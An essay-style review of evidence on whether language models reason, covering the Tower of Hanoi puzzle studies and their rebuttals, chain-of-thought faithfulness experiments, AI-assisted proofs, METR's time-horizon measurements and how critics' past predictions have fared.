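The best-known evidence for a breakdown comes from an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added, while the rules stay the same. A program can check every move. Some of the same researchers had already worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, which used altered school word problems.

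In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the seven onto it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

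| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves at size n | A size at which models mostly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Get n actors and n agents across | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
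| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long chain of thought switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored close to zero. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shortened near the point of failure, although the models had usually used far less than their allowance of 64,000 tokens.

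In their most damaging test, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers had expected that carrying out a known method would take much less work than finding one, so they concluded that the models could not reliably follow logical steps. Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He took the result to show that even the newest models fail to reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data.

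The number of moves alone does not explain the failures. Claude solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it typically went wrong by the fourth of the 11 moves in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That would suggest the models' skill depends on how often a puzzle appears in their training data, which is a weaker claim than that they cannot reason.

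### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

The first reply came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, raised three objections to the experiments.

One objection was that long solutions do not fit within the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens a move, a 13-disk solution takes roughly 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. This is true of the largest towers, and Apple's revised paper drops those with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing there. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stopped early because the list looked too long to write. Some evidence supports him. One model's output broke off with the explanation that this was "to avoid making this too long". When Sean Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle,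 its chain of thought soon described writing out all 1,023 moves by hand as "impossible". A tester quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, a round-up of reactions, found that above about seven disks Claude Sonnet described the algorithm and then wrote its solution without working through individual moves.

Critics also objected, correctly, that "The Illusion of Thinking" had counted impossible puzzles as failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out and notes that the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, so the error affected part of the graph but not the early failures.

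Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The test shows that the models know the method, but not that they worked it out, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise that must appear many times in their training text. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure step-by-step reasoning, and compare writing the program to using software in an integration exam.

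That answer is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in their test that supplied the algorithm. If the models already knew the Hanoi method, including it in the prompt could hardly help them. Shojaee and colleagues respond with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for it tries each legal move in turn and backs up from dead ends. A model that followed it still had to search for the solution, so the test did not separate executing a plan from finding one.

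### Why a sudden collapse proves little

Critics have drawn conclusions from how abruptly the scores fall. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that as problems grow, a model's accuracy should decline gradually if it really carries out an algorithm and drop sharply if it relies on rough patterns.

A sharp drop in accuracy on larger puzzles doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, because small errors compound, as in LeCun's argument about long texts. A model that understood the Tower of Hanoi completely and got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish an 8-disk tower without error in 77% of attempts, a 10-disk tower in 36% and a 12-disk tower in 2%. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so a constant error rate per move produces a steep fall in accuracy. Utsho and colleagues give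 the formula for this calculation in their description of the puzzle.

Apple's records of where the first mistake happened are better evidence. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50. At that rate, about 2% per move, the models would have failed nearly half of the five-disk towers, but they solved almost all of them. So the chance of a mistake on each move rose with the size of the puzzle. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it had passed move 100 with 10. A system that applied one rule consistently would not do this, though a model that had stopped working through the moves one by one might.

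### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

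On River Crossing, by contrast, when the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled as many as 100 pairs, which takes about 200 crossings. With a boat for four, these puzzles have a simple solution in which two pairs cross and one returns, over and over, so every actor stays with their own agent. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs, which also weakens the original comparison between puzzles.

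In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested whether models can carry out a plan they are given. They put the best strategy for Checker Jumping in the prompt, gave the model one position at a time and asked for the next move. Models almost always got most moves right, but at a few positions they were wrong more than half the time, and these positions differed between models. With a vote over repeated answers, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 100% of runs with 14 checkers of each colour, 0% with 15 and 96% with 16.

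Voting among a model's answers helps only if the model is usually right. If it gets a move right 92% of the time, and the program accepts an answer once it is eight votes ahead, a wrong answer wins about once in 300 million moves, assuming the errors are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this method to solve a Tower of Hanoi with more than a million moves, giving each move to a separate call to a model. But if a model is right only 40% of the time and its errors agree, more votes make a wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé got around such positions by having the model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions, which let it reach the difficult move in a different context. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves.

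These results don't fully support either side. The model failed at particular positions, which would not happen if it executed the strategy as a program does. But it got hundreds of moves right and recovered when it came to the same position from a few moves earlier, which a model that only imitated the look of a solution would not do. The outside program also did a good part of the work by keeping track of the position and deciding which answers to accept.

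Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain size, which differed for each puzzle, and doing better on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. Sébastien Bubeck, now at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He offered no measurements, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Both reruns from 2026 used models older than GPT-5.5, so they neither confirm nor refute his claim.

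### Irrelevant steps, dots and steps one can remove

The claim that the written steps do not produce the answer rests on a different kind of experiment. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's laboratory trained small networks with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained the maze, a record of a search and the correct path.

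The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For every open cell it reaches, A* adds the steps taken so far to the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A cell three steps from the start that lies five columns and two rows from the goal gets 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. A* always explores the cell with the lowest total next. Since every line of the record follows from these rules, a program can check whether a network's written search is valid.

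The researchers then trained some networks on search records that belonged to other mazes. These networks found correct paths about as often as the ones trained on the right records, and they did better on kinds of maze that were not in the training data. Networks trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search and still gave the right path. Further training by reinforcement learning made more answers correct without making the written searches more valid. The length of a written search also had little relation to the difficulty of the maze.

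This is strong evidence that intermediate text can help a network even if its content is irrelevant to the problem. It is less clear how far this extends to commercial models, because a large model has learned from pretraining what usually follows "so x must be 12", while a small network trained only on mazes has learned no other use for words.

A 2024 New York University study, described in Quanta, replaced the words in a model's chain of thought with strings of dots and found that the dots could work as well. William Merrill, one of its authors, concluded that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". The dots probably help because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute before it answers. When a model writes an intermediate result, that result goes back into the network's first layer and can start the next step, but a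 dot is the same in every problem, so it can't pass on a result. Dots should therefore help most when a network can do the work in parallel, and least when each step depends on the one before.

In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley reported that between 30% and 60% of the steps in larger open models' chains of thought had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps barely lowered performance. By these figures, the other 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Some of the steps with minimal impact may have been checks. If a model works out a number and then confirms it a second way, deleting the confirmation doesn't change the answer, and the same is true of a careful student's work.

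*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are mostly robust to tampering with their chains of thought, though changes of style affect them. A model could be robust because it doesn't use the text or because it corrects the altered parts. The tampering also significantly changed how efficiently the models reasoned, which suggests that they were using the text.

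### Kambhampati's hypothesis

Kambhampati thinks the text prompts approximate retrieval by adding material to the context that makes a useful answer more likely. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter. This would explain why irrelevant searches and dots can work, and why models improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can train them on checked answers.

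He also argues from the training task that describing one's reasoning step by step before giving the solution is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That may be true if the description has to be an accurate report on the model's own workings, but for many problems writing the steps is easier than guessing the answer. Few people could guess 47 × 86, but most could write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282 and add them to get 4,042.

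In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) advise the field to stop calling the text a model produces before its answer "thinking". They object that the word gives users false confidence and steers research. People who read length as effort, for instance, will take a longer chain as a sign of better reasoning. The paper points out that DeepSeek's training rewarded only the final answer, so a faulty chain that ended correctly received the same reward as a valid one. An early version of the model mixed English and Chinese in its chains. The company trained the released version to do this less, which made the text easier to read but did not show that it was any truer.

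The position paper claims less than its title suggests. It says the evidence shows that the prompt and the intermediate text often do not lead to the answer in a way that a reader could follow as logic. It does not deny that intermediate text improves results, or that researchers may discover how it helps the model.

DeepSeek had highlighted a moment when its model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the word cannot mark a change of mind, because the model has no internal state to change and its next step differs only by one extra token. This argument goes too far, because a model can compute something before any word of it appears. Anthropic's study of rhyming found the planned word in Claude's activations before the model wrote the line. Experiments would have to determine whether "aha" ever reflects such a computation.

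### Imitated reasoning and inaccurate reports

Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie accept that the models imitate, but argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* that a model can learn to reason by imitating people who think out loud, as long as it then tests its steps, notices errors and tries again. They think Bender and her co-authors were right about early language models, but now want to drop the parrot metaphor, partly because a parrot learns nothing from its own speech and partly because people who believe in the metaphor may underestimate the risks of these systems.

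Kempt and Lavie discuss the view that people reason from expectations about causes, which let them reject an impossible claim even if it resembles a true one. A model without such expectations may treat two problems alike because they look alike, so Kempt and Lavie expect its reasoning to be brittle.

The experiments with dots are a bigger problem for their account than they recognize. The account depends on models gaining information from what they write, and a string of dots contains none. If dots worked as well as words for large models on hard problems, the imitation of thinking out loud would be a by-product of some other process.

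Even given that result, an inaccurate report of how one reached an answer does not show that one reached it without reasoning. The position paper itself cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for the point that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about what went on in their heads. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was similarly inaccurate.

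This reply has two limits. First, Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the raw text a model writes before its answer from an explanation given afterwards, and their criticism concerns the raw text. Second, the comparison with people shows only that a model could reason and still report its reasoning wrongly. Evidence that it does reason has to come from what it can do.

### A test that could separate recall from reasoning

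The claim that models do approximate retrieval is no easier to refute for chains of thought than it was for disguised planning problems. Kambhampati says Apple exposed the limit of what models had practised, and that newer models have pushed this limit outwards. This explanation fits both failure and success, since it attributes failure to too little practice and success to more practice.

A sharper test would use a procedure that is easy to state, with random details. A prompt could name ten books on a shelf and list 300 random swaps of two positions. No training text contains the final order, and a guess has a one in 3.6 million chance of being right. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time should reach the correct order in 74% of attempts with 300 swaps and 55% with 600. If accuracy followed that curve well beyond any length the model had practised, the model would be carrying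 out the procedure with occasional slips. If accuracy fell much faster, as it did on the eight-disk tower, the model would be failing to follow the procedure itself.

The same puzzle could show whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Halfway through, an experimenter could swap two books in the order the model has just written down and let it continue. If the two books are still swapped in the final answer, the model was calculating from the written order. If the answer is right although the model never wrote a correction, the model was not relying on that order.

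Kambhampati could still reply that the model had retrieved the general procedure of tracking swaps from its training text. That is probably true, but people learn most of the procedures they use the same way. Once a model can reliably apply a retrieved procedure to details that were not in its training text, the "recall" and "reasoning" explanations predict the same behaviour on that task. They make different predictions about whether a model can devise a procedure nobody has written down, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence on that question than any puzzle. Outsiders can't easily study how the models found those proofs, because OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind its result on Erdős's conjecture, and the leading American developers keep the raw text to themselves.

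### What each claim implies about general intelligence

If accuracy collapsed beyond a fixed size however developers trained and used the models, general intelligence would need a different kind of system, because much skilled work consists of long series of dependent steps. The reruns suggest that the limit varies, since it differs between puzzles and GPT-5.2 got much further when a program let it look ahead and vote. On this evidence, the remaining gap to general intelligence is mostly a matter of reliability, which people can measure and recent models still need to improve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Most of the mistakes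 involved reading images, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

The claim that a model's written steps do not produce its answer implies almost nothing about how far the model is from human ability, because a system could match people at every intellectual task and still write a misleading account of how it did so. The claim matters more for whether anyone should rely on that account. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that researchers need the right answer for the right reason if they are to trust these systems, and not only in fields where they can check the result.

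If, as Kambhampati's recall hypothesis holds, models succeed by practising on enough examples with answers that a program can check, their ability should extend about as far as such practice does. General intelligence would then be much further off in law, history or management than in mathematics.

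## The claim that success stops where answers cannot be checked

In 2026 this claim became the main form of the critique. Critics such as Marcus accept that language models now solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they attribute this success to the fact that a computer can check the answers in those fields, which researchers call verifiable domains. They expect models to do much worse at work such as business strategy, where no program can reliably tell a good strategy from a bad one.

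### What a checker contributes

Software that checks answers can mark millions of attempts during training to supply the reward. Once the model is in use, the software can discard wrong answers before anyone sees them. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best systems work is that the ordinary software around them guides and verifies their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean.

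A filter can make up for a very unreliable model. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts and a checker rejects every false proof, the chance of at least one correct proof is 99.3%. Now suppose the checker is replaced by a human judge who accepts every good answer but also 5% of the bad ones. The judge would accept about 5 good answers and 250 bad ones, so only 2% of the accepted answers would be good. The same judge would be adequate for a better model. If half of the attempts were good, about 95% of the accepted answers would be good.

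The claim that success depends on filtering needs a different test from the claim that it depends on the training reward. If a model finds a result without a checker, that counts against the claim about filtering. Only success at work that no program could have marked in training counts against the claim about the reward.

### Three proofs, with different amounts of help

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May seems to have needed little help. Mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements of points looked roughly like square grids. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the problem in one shot. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether the proof had relied on anything outside the model's chain of thought, such as Lean, he replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy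 Gowers published remarks on the disproof the same month. Even Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the disproof "clearly impressive".

If Bubeck's account is right, a model can produce an important proof without a mechanical filter. Its skill may still come from years of checkable practice problems, so the result does not refute the claim about the reward.

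The Riemann hypothesis needed much more of both kinds of help. It is about how regularly prime numbers occur. In the version that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains, the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than √n from the number expected if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,630. The actual number is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000.

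Levent Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that he had been combining two ideas from a simplified setting and had guided the work to the real problem it resembled, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example concerns an older proof of a related hypothesis. That proof relies on a function being able to vanish several times at one point, as x² does at zero, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate this with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

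The claimed proof had to be checked formally because Alpöge released no readable paper. Williams estimates that Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean are probably more than people had ever written in the language. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks matched four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core.

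In December, a third result combined little human direction with a formal check. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the vectors of a space while preserving sums and multiples. A rotation about an axis, for example, moves most lines but maps the axis onto itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must similarly map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample, signed by Claude. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports (December 2026) that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers.

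The three cases show that finding a proof doesn't always require a checker, but having one makes a great difference to whether anyone should believe the proof. In the sarcastically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while authors had retracted several that had none. In a field with no equivalent of Lean, errors like those in the retracted results would be harder to find.

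### Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He said the AI had not worked alone, and that a general intelligence would not have needed Alpöge to guide it. He had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. The proof also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, had built over several years. Marcus thinks such a library is of little use for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

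The point about human guidance is right for this proof but not for AI mathematics as a whole. Torres, summarising Quanta's coverage, contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In some other cases the person who wrote the prompt had no formal mathematical expertise. The point about new concepts was premature, as Marcus conceded by writing "so far", because nobody could have digested 17 million lines in two days. Alpöge described one of the ideas he started from as "new and shocking".

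Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one respect, because it could only play chess. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its own reasoning, and it also does research calculations in physics. But a program can check the answers in all these fields, so the breadth of the models' success doesn't refute Marcus's narrower claim that success stops where answers can't be checked.

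Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Marcus about powerful AI, sets nearly the same limit. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". They disagree about how much can be tested, with Marcus thinking mainly of mathematics and Yudkowsky including making AI better at making AI.

Marcus's examples of other fields also differ in how easily answers can be checked. A biologist can test a prediction by experiment, and people can see whether a robot folded a shirt, though these checks are slow or expensive. If each check costs $1,000, finding a correct answer costs about $1 million on average when a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and $2,000 when it is right half the time. Better models could therefore make filtering practical in such fields without an equivalent of Lean. A contract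 negotiation may have no check at all, because nobody can rerun the talks with a different offer.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the result on different grounds. They argue that proving a theorem historically required grasping the ideas that make it true, which mathematicians could then share and build on. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, because they could in principle work through it themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a program can check a formal proof without understanding it. But they think mathematicians also want proofs to be intelligible and shareable and to give people insight, and they argue that the AI proofs have not done this.

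Many mathematicians share the complaint. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The mathematician Terence Tao has urged his field to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it. Alpöge admitted he couldn't produce anything readable. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, a figure Marcus repeated, but later called the number a joke. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the real length is about 60,000 pages.

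This complaint has limited force as an argument about what machines can do. A theorem with an unreadable proof is still true, and the model that found the proof did something no person had done. But the complaint fits the verifiable-domain version of the claim well. The proof passed Lean's check that each step follows, but it has so far failed to give mathematicians insight, which no program can check. The five-page counterexample is a better test. If mathematicians learn something from it that they can use elsewhere, a model will have produced an argument with the qualities De Toffoli and Duede ask for.

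### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Theoretical physics is a natural test of transfer because it relies heavily on mathematics, but its calculations rarely come with formal proofs. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 research calculations whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. One is to find the width of the dominant pattern at a given height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow in three dimensions.

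The agents worked alone for up to eight hours on most problems, without hints or feedback on whether their answers were right. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search, at an average cost under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open-weight models 27 and 21. The team initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but on rechecking, the experts found errors in their own solutions.

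The weaker models sometimes made the mistake expected from approximate retrieval. On a problem that adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four, Gemini and one of the open-weight models applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra and Opus got the right answer. Astra also solved 46 problems without web access, which the team takes as a sign that it has memorised much of the physics literature, but it had evidently learned to adapt that literature too.

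This is good evidence that skill carries over from mathematics to a neighbouring field without a proof checker. It doesn't contradict the critics' claim, because Chandra and colleagues chose problems with numerical answers, and developers can easily reward a model for getting those right. They stress that such a calculation comes late in research, after physicists have constructed a theory, decided which questions to ask of it and turned one into something they can compute. In their experience, when current agents are asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues think this may help explain why agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They admit that they can't quantify these impressions and that other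 researchers may have had different experiences.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models both on tasks whose answers can be checked and on tasks whose answers cannot. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

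Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

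The critics would predict these results, which bear on the claim more directly than any other evidence. But a model can improve and still score zero when its work is graded only as useful or not, as earlier models did on exact arithmetic. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. There should have been little such improvement if training on checkable problems helped only with those problems and nothing else in training helped with the others.

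Checkability may not be the main obstacle in practice. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs its researchers gave them that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Such code can be run and measured, so we would expect a higher success rate if checkability alone determined success. The difficulty may lie in large, untidy systems whose requirements nobody has fully written down. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

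### A direct test of transfer

Existing comparisons mix many kinds of training, so they can't show what caused an improvement. A developer could test whether the gains transfer by giving a copy of a model further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then compare the original and the copy, without knowing which wrote which answer, on work that no program can mark, such as choosing a research question, advising on a dispute or explaining a proof. The test would confirm the critics' claim only if the copy did much better on new checkable problems but no better in the experts' judgment. If it improved on both, the claim would be false at least for that kind of work.

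The critics would also need to say beforehand which fields they count as uncheckable. Otherwise, they could call a field checkable once models succeed in it. Marcus's list of biology, business and robotics is a start, though he gives no level of performance that would change his mind. METR's two tasks are more precise. If models designed tests that METR's staff found useful and matched people at scoring arguments, the claim would be hard to defend for those tasks. If several new generations of models did no better on them while the time horizon kept doubling, the claim would look much stronger.

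### How far checking can reach

If skills learned on checkable problems don't transfer to fields where answers can't be checked, general intelligence is a long way off, however many theorems models prove. Developers would need experts to grade attempts in each of those fields. At an hour per attempt, grading a million attempts would take 500 experts a full year, and they would often disagree. Even their grades wouldn't provide a reliable reward for decisions whose results take a decade to appear.

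If transfer holds, models could manage open-ended work fairly soon. At the current pace measured by METR, tasks that take a person a working month would come within reach in nine or ten months, and open-ended work would follow after some delay. The gap Naam measures, a factor of 33, suggests a delay of roughly 18 months, or about five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the delay may be lengthening.

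Yudkowsky's point suggests one way the gap could shrink even if transfer is weak. Much of AI research is testable work, such as making training faster or a network more accurate, and models that excel at it might help find ways to learn from fewer and less reliable judgments. Choosing which research to pursue is harder to test, and METR's results suggest that people are still better than models at the related job of designing useful evaluations.

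## Critics' predictions about the next models, and how they scored

Several critics predicted what the next models would be unable to do, and many of those predictions can now be scored. Most of the ones covered here are Gary Marcus's, because he has published the most. Counting his correct predictions isn't enough to judge his record, because his opponents expected many of the same things.

### What a hit is worth

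A prediction is easy to score if it names a task, a date and a threshold, and if someone other than the forecaster decides the result. The forecasts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made on 1 January 2018 meet most of these conditions. Each states that something will happen "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to end after 2049. Every year he scores the ones whose outcome is known, as in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). He judges them himself, but anyone can check the dates. A forecast that models will still make things up has no threshold, so a single invented fact could count as a success.

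A hit is also weak evidence for a critic's theory if everyone expected it. Suppose the critic's theory gives each of ten outcomes a 95% chance, and the rival theory gives each 90%. If all ten happen, the evidence favours the critic's theory by (0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1. If the critic's theory gives one outcome an 80% chance and the rival gives it 10%, that single hit favours the critic's theory 8 to 1. In the first example, one miss would more than cancel ten hits, because the rival theory gave each miss a 10% chance and the critic's theory gave it 5%.

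### The prompts that defeated GPT-3

In August 2020, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) presented six prompts that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's continuation has the person saw the door in half. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They said that GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses and that a hundred times more data had helped only a bit. They didn't say which later model would still fail, so readers inferred that forecast from their explanation.

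The six tests came from a set of 157, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they wrote the prompts to be difficult and dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 continued sensibly.

In March 2022 Gary Smith, another sceptic, tried the prompts again and found that GPT-3 now gave sensible answers to two of them. It also answered several of his own questions sensibly, including some it had got wrong a day earlier. He suspected that OpenAI's 40 contractors were writing the answers by hand. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), the company denied this and Smith accepted he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced examples for post-training, so some of the improvement may have come from that and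 not from the model's size.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander ran all six prompts on the newer GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6 (*My Bet*, Alexander 2022). He also gave it between five and seven out of nine on prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2. He tried similar prompts to check that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples. He took the results as a reason to expect that the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would also disappear within a year or two.

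Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had rerun only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. This is a good objection, because a model that got each prompt right half the time at random would get at least four of six old failures right in about one attempt in three, without having improved. To address this, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 prompts in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. GPT-3 got 50% right, up from 45% in 2020, but it failed some that it had once got right. In 2020 it had worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus graded strictly, though, and marked one answer about eating soup as a failure only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They also noticed that the bizarre answers had mostly disappeared and that the remaining errors were subtler.

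*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the prompts Alexander had used. The model came out in March 2023, less than three years after Marcus published his examples. A model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts. The prompts were famous by then, so they may have been in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple and GPT-4 did just as well, and another pointed out that the web pages quoting the prompts mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, but this is thin evidence against memorization.

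Marcus might say that the examples were not his actual prediction. In the comments on a post by Alexander, someone who appears to be Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations or reasoning. That claim is harder to score because developers did not rely on scaling alone.

### LeCun's table and Hofstadter's bridge

Yann LeCun went further than Marcus and Davis by naming something he thought no model trained on text could ever learn. In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he argued that babies acquire common sense mostly by watching the world. His example was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger GPT would not learn it.

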